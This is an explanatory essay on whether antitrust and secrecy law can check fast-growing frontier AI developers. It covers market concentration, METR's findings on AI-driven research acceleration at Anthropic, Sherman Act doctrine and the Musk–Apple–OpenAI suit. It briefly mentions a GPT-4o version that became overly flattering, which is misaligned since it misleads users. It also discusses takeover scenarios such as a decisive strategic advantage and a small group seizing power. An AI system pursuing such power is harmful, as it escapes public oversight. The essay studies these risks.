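# Can antitrust law and government secrecy contain fast-growing AI developers?

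## What does it mean to contain an AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power, money and rare skill, so few companies do it. In law and politics, containing a developer means keeping its power open to public review and reversal. Engineers also use the word for confining an AI system so that it cannot act outside its test environment. That is a separate problem, because a company could confine all its models perfectly without being accountable to anyone.

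Antitrust law and secrecy law, both older than the AI industry, look like possible ways to contain an AI developer. Antitrust law restrains companies that suppress competition, and secrecy law lets governments keep inventions and research from spreading.

### Three routes to unchecked power

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class the concentration of power as a systemic risk, which arises from the way AI fits into economies and governments and can occur even if no AI system misbehaves. Responsibility for such a harm spreads over many actors, and Grey and Segerie consider traditional accountability inadequate for it. A single developer's power could escape control in three ways.

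Market dominance is the most familiar kind of power an AI developer could gain. One company comes to supply most of the AI that other businesses and public agencies depend on, and can then set prices and decide who gets access. This dominance is fairly easy to notice, because customers complain and sales leave records.

A large capability lead held in private is harder to notice. The company keeps models well ahead of anything on sale and uses them for its own purposes, above all to build the next model. Its market share may be modest. A mild version already exists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, known to outside reviewers as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. All three are better than any model the public has seen, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic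 on the cusp of RSI?*

The remaining way for a developer to escape containment is to fuse with a state. A government might nationalise a developer, or come to rely on it so heavily that officials no longer want to check it, or no longer can. In the extreme case, a few people at the top of the government and the developer could use this fusion to seize power.

These routes reinforce one another. By Todd's count in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue grew at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. That revenue pays for the computing power that builds a private lead, and a large enough lead will interest any government.

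### Decisive strategic advantage

The extreme case of a private lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives his definition of the term: "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project with that advantage could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

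Bostrom's argument depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. In the historical races he looked at, the leader was ahead by a few months to a few years. How much such a lead matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind trails by a factor of about 1.4; if it doubles every month, the rival trails by a factor of 64. A rapid takeoff, a short passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it, can therefore turn an ordinary lead into an overwhelming one, even if the second project has already begun its own takeoff. The gap also depends on how quickly ideas leak and on whether a government regulates the winner or takes away its gains. Bostrom distinguishes the size of the group that builds the system from the size of the group that controls it, since a handful of people may command a project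 that thousands work on.

The main objection is that leads tend to stay short. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to the same guide, points out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at worst stay within one country or wartime coalition. A small group with better tools still does less research than everybody else combined, and it normally earns most by selling what it has. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he found conceivable but unlikely. He also thought a state would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let the firm start taking the world's resources unpunished.

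Christiano's objection is strong when a company sells its best models, but weaker when it holds them back to speed up its own research, because technology that outsiders can't use spreads slowly. If a state stops the company through confiscation, the power passes to that state, which is the third route again.

Bostrom also asked whether governments would see such a project coming, in a passage that Carrigan reproduces in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not then seem to be looking very hard. But once prestigious scientists believed that superintelligence might be close, he thought the agencies would probably start to monitor the people involved, and the state could promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. Carrigan finds this politically naive, not least because it assumes that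 technology firms are not already tied to the national security infrastructure. This matters for containment because a state that is a developer's customer or partner may know about the project and have no interest in restraining it.

Frontier training now takes large data centres, and the leading companies are well known. This makes AI projects easier to find than Bostrom expected, since he thought they would be hard to monitor because the research needed only a personal computer. But outsiders still cannot easily see how capable the models inside these companies have become, or how fast they are improving.

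### How fast capability is moving

The most widely cited measure is the 50% time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task in a large set takes a human expert. For each AI system, it then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the system can work unattended.

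*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a January 2026 revision of the measure, METR (2026) said its original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the chart before its latest update.

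The scale is imprecise at its upper end. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limit. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found difficulty almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so the correction makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 somewhat less impressive but does not diminish the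 later gains.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update introduces much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, progress on some capabilities remains exponential, but the models do worse where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

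### AI in AI research

A developer whose models speed up its own research could widen its lead without hiring anyone. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, at the company's invitation, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the findings at length. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

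METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, an estimate METR calls very uncertain. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion either. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make growth since then look faster by comparison.

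None of this yet amounts to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The more dramatic productivity figures are doubtful. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

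Other tests suggest slower progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each one-percent speedup costs roughly $2,500 in human effort. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated that people become more cost-effective above a budget of between $0 and $3,300. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of only about 1 and 1.5 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal usage data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

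Neither result refutes the Anthropic finding. The speedrun test used older models than the ones METR saw at Anthropic, and it used code that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Naam had almost no Anthropic data. A company can double its pace while people still choose the direction and fix the failures. That is already a problem for courts and agencies, because twice as much changes during an inquiry.

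### Two bodies of law

The United States Congress passed the Sherman Act, the country's first federal antitrust statute, in 1890, when combinations known as trusts controlled oil, sugar and other industries. Antitrust law protects competition, and through it the customers who would otherwise pay more or get less. It applies to conduct in markets, such as conspiring with rivals, merging with them or shutting them out. A company that becomes very large by offering a better product does not break the law by doing so. Antitrust law is poorly suited to power exercised outside markets, such as a developer's use of an unreleased model for its own research.

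Secrecy law governs who may learn something, but it puts few limits on the power the holder gains from knowing it. Classification and invention secrecy orders keep information from foreign adversaries, export controls require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad, and trade secret law protects private owners' information from competitors. These rules can even increase the holder's power. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI, but with a tighter race in which developers skip safety measures that take time. By the same reasoning, secrecy may slow the race, but it leaves the knowledge in fewer hands.

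### Four tests of containment

Neither antitrust law nor secrecy law was made to limit a company's power as such, so their own standards of success don't measure containment. A court can restore competition in a market, or an agency can keep a design secret, without containing any developer. Four tests measure containment more closely. They are a working standard that no statute lists. METR is a private body, but its investigation of Anthropic illustrates what is needed to meet each test.

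The test of sight is whether a public institution can see the development at all. METR saw a great deal, but only by invitation, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive material that could also give other developers a road map. Developers' reports on themselves are a poor substitute for outside scrutiny. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and its August 2026 risk report placed its models below that threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In a May review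 of the company's previous report, METR (2026) had already found its conclusion on automated research inadequately supported.

An institution passes the test of authority if it can lawfully act on what it sees. METR could publish its opinion, within the limits of the redactions, but it could not order a pause, demand a document or impose a fine.

The third test is whether the institution can act before its information is badly out of date. METR's review took eleven weeks, which would be quick for any regulator. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, Anthropic made as much progress during the review as it would previously have made in about five months. It also finished training at least one more model.

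The test of reversal is whether someone else can review what the institution does and undo it. This is partly a practical matter, since nobody can recall a model once copies of it have spread. It is also a constitutional matter, which applies to governments as much as to companies. An agency that watched every laboratory, had power over all of them and acted within days would pass the tests of sight, authority and time. But if it acted in secret and no court or legislature could review its decisions, the agency would hold the unchecked power instead of the developers.

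## Is frontier AI heading towards monopoly?

How much antitrust law can help contain AI developers depends partly on whether one company comes to supply most of the market for frontier AI. Such a company would be an obvious target for the law, but several companies that keep overtaking one another would not. Economists and lawyers disagree about which outcome is more likely, and much of their disagreement is about whether AI is a natural monopoly.

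A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. Economists call this property subadditive cost. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split that quantity into Q1 and Q2, cost is subadditive when C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2). *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, illustrates this with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone builds a second factory, competition pushes the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner recovers the cost of building their factory.

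### Why costs favour a few large developers

Frontier AI has a similar cost structure. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into three kinds. Pre-training, which creates the general model, is a large fixed cost. The computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each use. Answering one more customer's question costs very little, so the average cost falls as customers arrive. Because the same model can check code, edit text and plan holidays, a developer can also spread its training costs over many industries.

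Spending on computing power for frontier systems grew about threefold a year over fifteen years, according to figures Korinek and Vipra cite. In a market of fixed size, such growth steadily reduces the number of developers that can cover their costs. Suppose the whole industry earns $30 billion a year after running costs, and each developer must spend $3 billion a year on training to stay competitive. Ten developers can survive. If training costs triple while earnings double, only six can. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether costs or earnings will rise faster.

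Vipra and Korinek were more confident in 2023 that frontier AI was heading towards monopoly than they were a year later. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and their paper *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users compare two models' answers. OpenAI's best model would have beaten Google's in only about 55% of comparisons. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which resembles what economists call Bertrand competition, where firms selling near-identical products undercut one another until none earns a margin.

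A price war like this can still end in monopoly, as the ping-pong factories show. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies entered and lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Early entrants also benefit from customers' habits. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models under its own brand, together took 69% of spending on generative AI, compared with 7% for Google. A year later, OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, although its technical lead had almost gone.

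### Chips, clouds and user data

Developers also depend on suppliers, whose markets are more concentrated than the market for models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The American company Nvidia designed between 80 and 95% of the graphics chips used for AI, according to estimates from 2023. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and had 58.5% of contract chip manufacturing in 2022. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the smallest chips. In cloud computing, Amazon had more than 30% of the market and Microsoft about 20%, with Google third. Customers rarely move between clouds, because they would have to rework their software and pay to take their data out. Some businesses say even a 20% discount would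 not persuade them to switch.

Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several layers, can let a company use its power in a concentrated layer to gain power in a competitive one. Google has its own chips, cloud, data, models and applications. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models, so it could have denied OpenAI computing power. A large company can also absorb a rival without formally buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. A model's owner can also give its own applications better terms than independent applications built on the same model.

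Integration also has benefits. It removes the profit margin each separate supplier would add, and it can bring competition to a concentrated layer. Google's chips, for example, are among the few challengers to Nvidia's. The net effect of integration on concentration is hard to predict, so Goldstein and Salib leave it out of their analysis.

The remaining argument for concentration is about user data. The first successful application collects questions and corrections from its customers before its rivals do. If the developer uses them to improve the product, more customers come and the lead grows. Narechania and Sitaraman think this could give early movers an insurmountable advantage in some fields. Korinek and Vipra are more doubtful, since user data is not the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can even gain ground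 if the value of each extra batch of data falls steeply enough.

### The case that followers catch up

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, accept that AI models are expensive to train and cheap to use, but they argue that this leads to monopoly only if the fixed cost is large enough relative to demand. On their rough numbers, a $1 billion training run and about $5 billion in running costs gave OpenAI access to more than $10 billion in revenue in 2025. They argue that a market with such returns can support several entrants. The comparison favors their argument because it counts only one training run and omits the research that precedes it. They also acknowledge that frontier developers currently lose money, which they attribute mainly to investment in growth.

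Goldstein and Salib's main argument rests on three structural features of the industry. One is that followers can catch up cheaply. Training methods keep improving, so the cost of reaching a given capability halves about every eight months, according to an estimate they cite. They compare this to railways: if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, the first railway company would soon have faced a rival with much cheaper track. Performance also follows a power law, in which each further gain takes a much larger multiple of computing power. If doubling a model's performance takes a thousand times as much training compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still reach about 79% of its performance.

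Goldstein and Salib's best example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a clearly better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out its research, and that anyone can now copy V3's published method for about $5 million.

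Developers save less by following the leader closely than by staying further behind. If leaders' spending triples every year while the cost of a fixed capability halves every eight months, matching the leader's model of a year ago costs about a ninth of what the leader spends today. Matching its model of six months ago costs about a third. A third of a billion-dollar training run is still far more than most start-ups can afford. The two camps can both be right about costs, because reaching the frontier gets more expensive each year while matching last year's frontier gets cheaper.

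The second structural feature is the shift to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. The model produces many long chains of reasoning, and training reinforces those that reach correct answers. Progress then depends on how many good practice problems and virtual environments engineers build, and customers' conversations contribute little. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became too flattering. Goldstein and Salib admit that user data could matter again if models have to learn from work in the physical world, such as an electrician's.

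Goldstein and Salib's third point is that some market power may be useful. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In Aghion and Howitt's theory, innovation peaks where companies face enough competition to need new products but keep enough profit to pay for them. About four developers at the frontier, with cheap imitators a few months behind, might be close to that point. Even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would have the government do nothing about it for now. Unlike their other two points, this one is about what to do about market power, not whether it will arise. It also covers only prices, quality and innovation, not how much power anyone should hold over the technology.

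All three points concern general-purpose models. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, though they note that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to enter Nvidia's market. The two sides therefore disagree less about chips and cloud computing than their titles suggest.

### Turnover, lag and prices

Since early 2024 the capability lead has changed hands often. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. After that, the leading model changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Of these models, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at just over three months. The count includes cases where a company replaced its own best model. Globaia, a website that plots the index, counts 12 changes between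 laboratories since GPT-4's release, but its scores differ from Epoch's and the number is only a rough guide.

Only a small group of developers trade places in the lead. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

Open-weight models are the best test of fast following, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Since January 2026, they have lagged the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is shorter than the six months Goldstein and Salib assume. The gap is 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was three months in the previous analysis, of October 2025 (Edwards and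 Emberson, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, 2026), but one extra month is too little to show a trend.

Falling prices also suggest that frontier AI is not heading towards monopoly. By Korinek and Vipra's count, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92% in under 20 months. In 2025 it charged $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) for o3 and later $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A developer can't make money for long from the same level of capability, so it has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

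The investment figures are more worrying. Epoch AI projects that the companies running the largest data centres will spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their quarterly spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Spending on this scale leaves fewer companies able to build the next frontier system without being owned by, funded by or renting computing power from a large cloud company, though it doesn't show that any one company is pulling ahead. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that open-weight models don't change this, because anyone running them for millions of users still needs the same chips and clouds.

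### What happens to a four-month lead

The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any lead that a developer holds in private. Such a lead could keep growing as each model speeds up work on the next. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop and see it as a separate route to monopoly, one that earlier digital platforms did not have.

A simple example shows when the loop produces a lasting lead. If a leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and one unit is the leader's average monthly progress over those four months, the gap is 4 units.

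If both companies advance by one unit a month, the rival stays four units, or four months, behind the leader. If the rival moves a quarter faster because imitation is easier than discovery, it catches up in 16 months.

Now suppose AI speeds up research enough to double a company's pace every year. If the rival's own models give it the same boost four months later, it stays four months behind the leader. But the leader makes more and more progress in four months, so the gap in progress doubles every year. If only the leader gets the boost, the time lag grows too.

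| Assumption | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | Time the rival then needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep a steady pace | 4 units | 4 units | 4 months |
| Both speed up as their own AI improves | 8 units | 16 units | 4 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 11 units | 38 units | 38 months |

Acceleration alone therefore does not make a lead last longer. The lead lasts if the rival cannot get the same acceleration, for instance because the leader withholds its best models or uses its higher revenue to buy computing power the rival can't afford. Korinek and Vipra's proposed remedies would address this by requiring developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. The loop may also be weaker than in the example. If each advance is harder to find than the last, much of the extra research speed only maintains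 the existing rate of progress.

The case in which both developers speed up is more harmful than its constant four-month delay suggests. After two years the leader is 16 units ahead, equal to 16 months of progress at the old pace. Bostrom makes this point about rapid progress. With such an advantage, four months might be enough for the leader to sign up the best customers or buy most of the available chips, and the rival would then no longer match the leader's progress four months later.

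If rivals share in the acceleration, their lag in months should hold roughly steady and the lead should keep changing hands, but if they don't, the lag should grow and one developer should keep the lead. The record of released models fits the more competitive pattern so far, but it is little evidence about unreleased ones. METR's review covered only Anthropic, so it could not show whether Anthropic's rivals had sped up as well.

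### From market share to wider power

Korinek and Vipra worry about concentrated power as well as high prices. Several laboratories aim to build artificial general intelligence, defined as a system able to perform any cognitive task a person can. Such a system could do the cognitive work in every industry, and the market for AI models would then be the entire economy. Whoever controlled that market would control something every other business needed, and Korinek and Vipra expect this to bring an unprecedented accumulation of social and political power. They call the scenario speculative and say little about how economic control would become political control.

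Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that, with today's technology, a few AI companies could gain great influence over the information people see and use their profits to buy political influence. If governments wait to see how the market develops, the companies will have time to entrench themselves and can then resist regulation. Vipra and Korinek's earlier paper lists a similar danger, regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

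Goldstein and Salib consider it plausible that AI companies could be immensely powerful without having market power. They describe a world in 2045 in which growth of 10% a year has raised global output to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as an American grocery chain's, so each earns $100 billion a year in profit. A court looking for monopoly power, meaning the ability to raise prices or shut out rivals, might find none in any of the four.

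## What can antitrust law do about a firm that grows by being better?

American courts read Section 2 of the Sherman Act as allowing even a monopoly to grow by making better products. Section 2 makes it an offence to monopolise a market or attempt to, and it applies to companies acting alone, while Section 1 covers agreements between companies. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court said a plaintiff must prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it wilfully acquired or kept that power, as opposed to growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell, which had 87% of the market for centrally monitored fire and burglar alarms, lost the case, largely because it had bought its main competitors.

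Lawyers now call the wilful part exclusionary conduct. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* uses a common definition, under which the conduct must be capable of creating or prolonging monopoly power by damaging rivals' opportunities. It must also bring consumers no benefit, be unnecessary for the benefit the company claims, or do harm out of proportion to that benefit. A better AI model also damages rivals' opportunities, but the improvement that hurts rivals benefits consumers.

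Courts once read Section 2 more broadly. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (*Alcoa*, 1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a successful competitor, "having been urged to compete, must not be turned upon when he wins". He still ruled against Alcoa, which supplied over 90% of new aluminium in the United States, mainly because it had kept adding capacity before anyone else could enter the market. Hand saw this as deliberate exclusion, although efficient companies also build ahead of demand.

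The Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A customer of a rival phone company had complained that Verizon gave competitors poor access to its network. The Court ruled for Verizon and said that merely having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is lawful. It reasoned that the hope of earning such prices encourages companies to invest, and that the prices attract new competitors. The Court also thought judges were badly placed to decide what a company should share with its rivals, and on what terms.

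This reasoning works best if competitors eventually arrive and high prices are the main harm in the meantime. Neither is certain for a developer whose AI speeds up its own research. In the 1970s some antitrust scholars proposed letting the government break up long-lasting monopolies without proving misconduct, but Congress never adopted the idea. Suing before the firm has a monopoly doesn't remove the need to prove misconduct, because a plaintiff alleging attempted monopolisation must prove exclusionary conduct as well as an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success.

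### A developer with 75% of the revenue

Suppose a frontier developer uses its own AI to speed up its research and gets ahead of its rivals. Customers prefer its models, and within two years it takes $75 billion of the $100 billion a year that the world spends on frontier models. It hasn't bought other companies or signed exclusive contracts. The Justice Department then sues under Section 2.

The government would have to prove that frontier models form a market of their own. Economists usually test a proposed market by imagining that one company sold everything in it and asking whether that company could profitably raise its prices by 5%. If running a model costs 55% of its price, the company's margin is 45%. A 5% price rise would then be profitable if the company lost less than 10% of its sales (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45)). If customers would move more than a tenth of their purchases to older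 or open-weight models, the market has to include those models too. Many customers probably would switch for routine office work, since open-weight models are only about four months behind, but fewer would for difficult research or programming.

The developer's share depends on how the market is defined. If including older and open-weight models adds $50 billion a year in sales, all by other companies, the share falls from 75% to 50%. In *Alcoa*, the company's share was similarly 33%, 64% or over 90%, depending on how the judges treated recycled aluminium and the metal Alcoa used in its own factories. Hand thought 90% was enough for a monopoly, 64% doubtful and 33% clearly too little. He left out the recycled metal and counted Alcoa's own use, which gave the highest figure. A court that followed his method might also count the AI a developer uses only for its own research, which brings in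 no revenue and so isn't included in its share of sales.

A large market share is only indirect evidence of monopoly power, but courts generally find a lasting share above about 70% persuasive if new competitors can't easily enter. The developer would point out that, until recently, the leading model changed every few weeks. The government would answer that rivals can no longer catch up because this developer's research is now accelerating faster than theirs. If the government had already won on market definition, it would probably win on monopoly power too.

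The case would then fail for lack of exclusionary conduct, because market power alone, however great, gives a court no authority to act. The developer got its 75% by using better research tools to make better models, which is a very clear example of a superior product and business acumen. Keeping its newest model for internal use wouldn't count as exclusionary either, because a company has no general duty to sell what it has never sold. The government could cite *Alcoa* and argue that the developer had rushed to improve its models before anyone else could enter, but few judges would accept that after *Trinko*.

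The antitrust case could become viable again if the developer used its position to block rivals' access to something they need. Lawyers call this foreclosure. Rivals can be cut off from inputs, such as chips and cloud computing, or from customers they can reach only through someone else's phone or operating system.

### Refusing to supply rivals

Suppose the developer also runs large data centres, rents computing power to smaller AI companies, and then cuts them off. American companies may generally choose whom they deal with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ski pass with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell that owner its lift tickets or to accept vouchers worth their full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because a jury could conclude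 that it had given up sales to harm a smaller competitor.

Later courts have kept this exception narrow. In *FTC v. Facebook*, a federal court rejected a claim that Facebook had illegally kept potential competitors' apps from connecting to its platform. Slawson sets out the three conditions that the court drew from earlier cases:

- The monopolist must have dealt with the rival before, voluntarily and presumably at a profit.
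- It must still sell the same product to other, similar customers.
- Its refusal must sacrifice short-term profit for an anticompetitive purpose.

The court also required that this purpose be the "only conceivable rationale" for the lost profit.

Slawson tests these conditions on a future in which Microsoft dominates cloud computing. If Microsoft cut off every AI customer except OpenAI while it had spare capacity to sell, the plaintiff would have an easy case. If Microsoft moved that capacity to its own AI division and its models improved a great deal, Microsoft would easily win. The case would be hard if its models improved only slightly. Microsoft could still call the improvement a conceivable reason for moving the capacity, and under the *Facebook* test that might be enough.

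A developer whose AI does much of its own research would find such a reason even more easily, since it can use almost any amount of computing power for further experiments. Slawson suggests that enforcers tell a genuine reason from a pretext by checking whether a company keeps devoting computing power to a model that has stopped improving. They could check this only if developers disclosed their training results, and Slawson proposes requiring them to.

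None of this would apply to a lead that a developer keeps private. A developer that has never offered its best model to anyone has no earlier dealings to break off and no similar customers whose treatment could be compared. The law is therefore harder on a developer that sells access to competitors and later stops than on one that never sells to them.

### Exclusive deals and Musk's lawsuit

An exclusive contract is illegal only if it closes a substantial part of the market to competitors, often at least 30 to 40% in court decisions. If the developer with 75% of revenue paid the largest phone makers to offer no other AI assistant, the government would have a much stronger case. Such payments were central to the judgment against Google in its search case. The developer could say that phone makers wanted the best assistant anyway, but it would then have to explain why it paid for exclusivity.

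Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI relied on a similar theory when they filed an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025 over the integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone. In passages of the complaint quoted in MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026), the companies argue that the deal made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the phone, so only OpenAI could benefit from billions of prompts from iPhone users, and competitors such as xAI's Grok could not grow or improve as quickly. They also accused Apple of pushing rival chatbots down its App Store rankings, which Apple denied.

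The harm this does depends partly on how valuable users' prompts are. If Korinek and Vipra are right that user data is not the main source of better models, losing the prompts hurts rivals less than losing the customers. They can also still offer iPhone users an ordinary app.

The court permanently dismissed the claims against Apple on 14 September 2026, after a confidential settlement (Infobae, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court also refused to let OpenAI see the settlement, because it was not relevant to the remaining claims. OpenAI has asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that its arrangement with Apple is not exclusive. X Corp and xAI, now part of SpaceX, replied in October that a jury should decide whether the deal is exclusive and how much of the market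 it closes to rivals (Koenig, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*, 2026).

Judge Mark Pittman has set the jury trial for 15 March 2027, 60 days later than planned, and expects it to last three or four days at most. He still has to rule on OpenAI's request, so the trial may never take place. Musk's other suit, over OpenAI's change to a for-profit company, raised different claims, and a jury in Oakland, California, found in May 2026 that he had filed it too late.

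A group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming it had weakened OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing services. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the remaining claims to arbitration.

### Tying and the AI Overviews suits

A company ties two products when it sells one only to customers who also take the other. If the 75% developer sold its models only to businesses that also bought its office software, rival makers of office software could challenge this as tying. They would have to show that the model and the software are separate products, each with its own demand, and that the developer has enough market power in models to force the software on customers. Showing that the products are separate is often difficult with AI, because companies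 build it into products they already sell.

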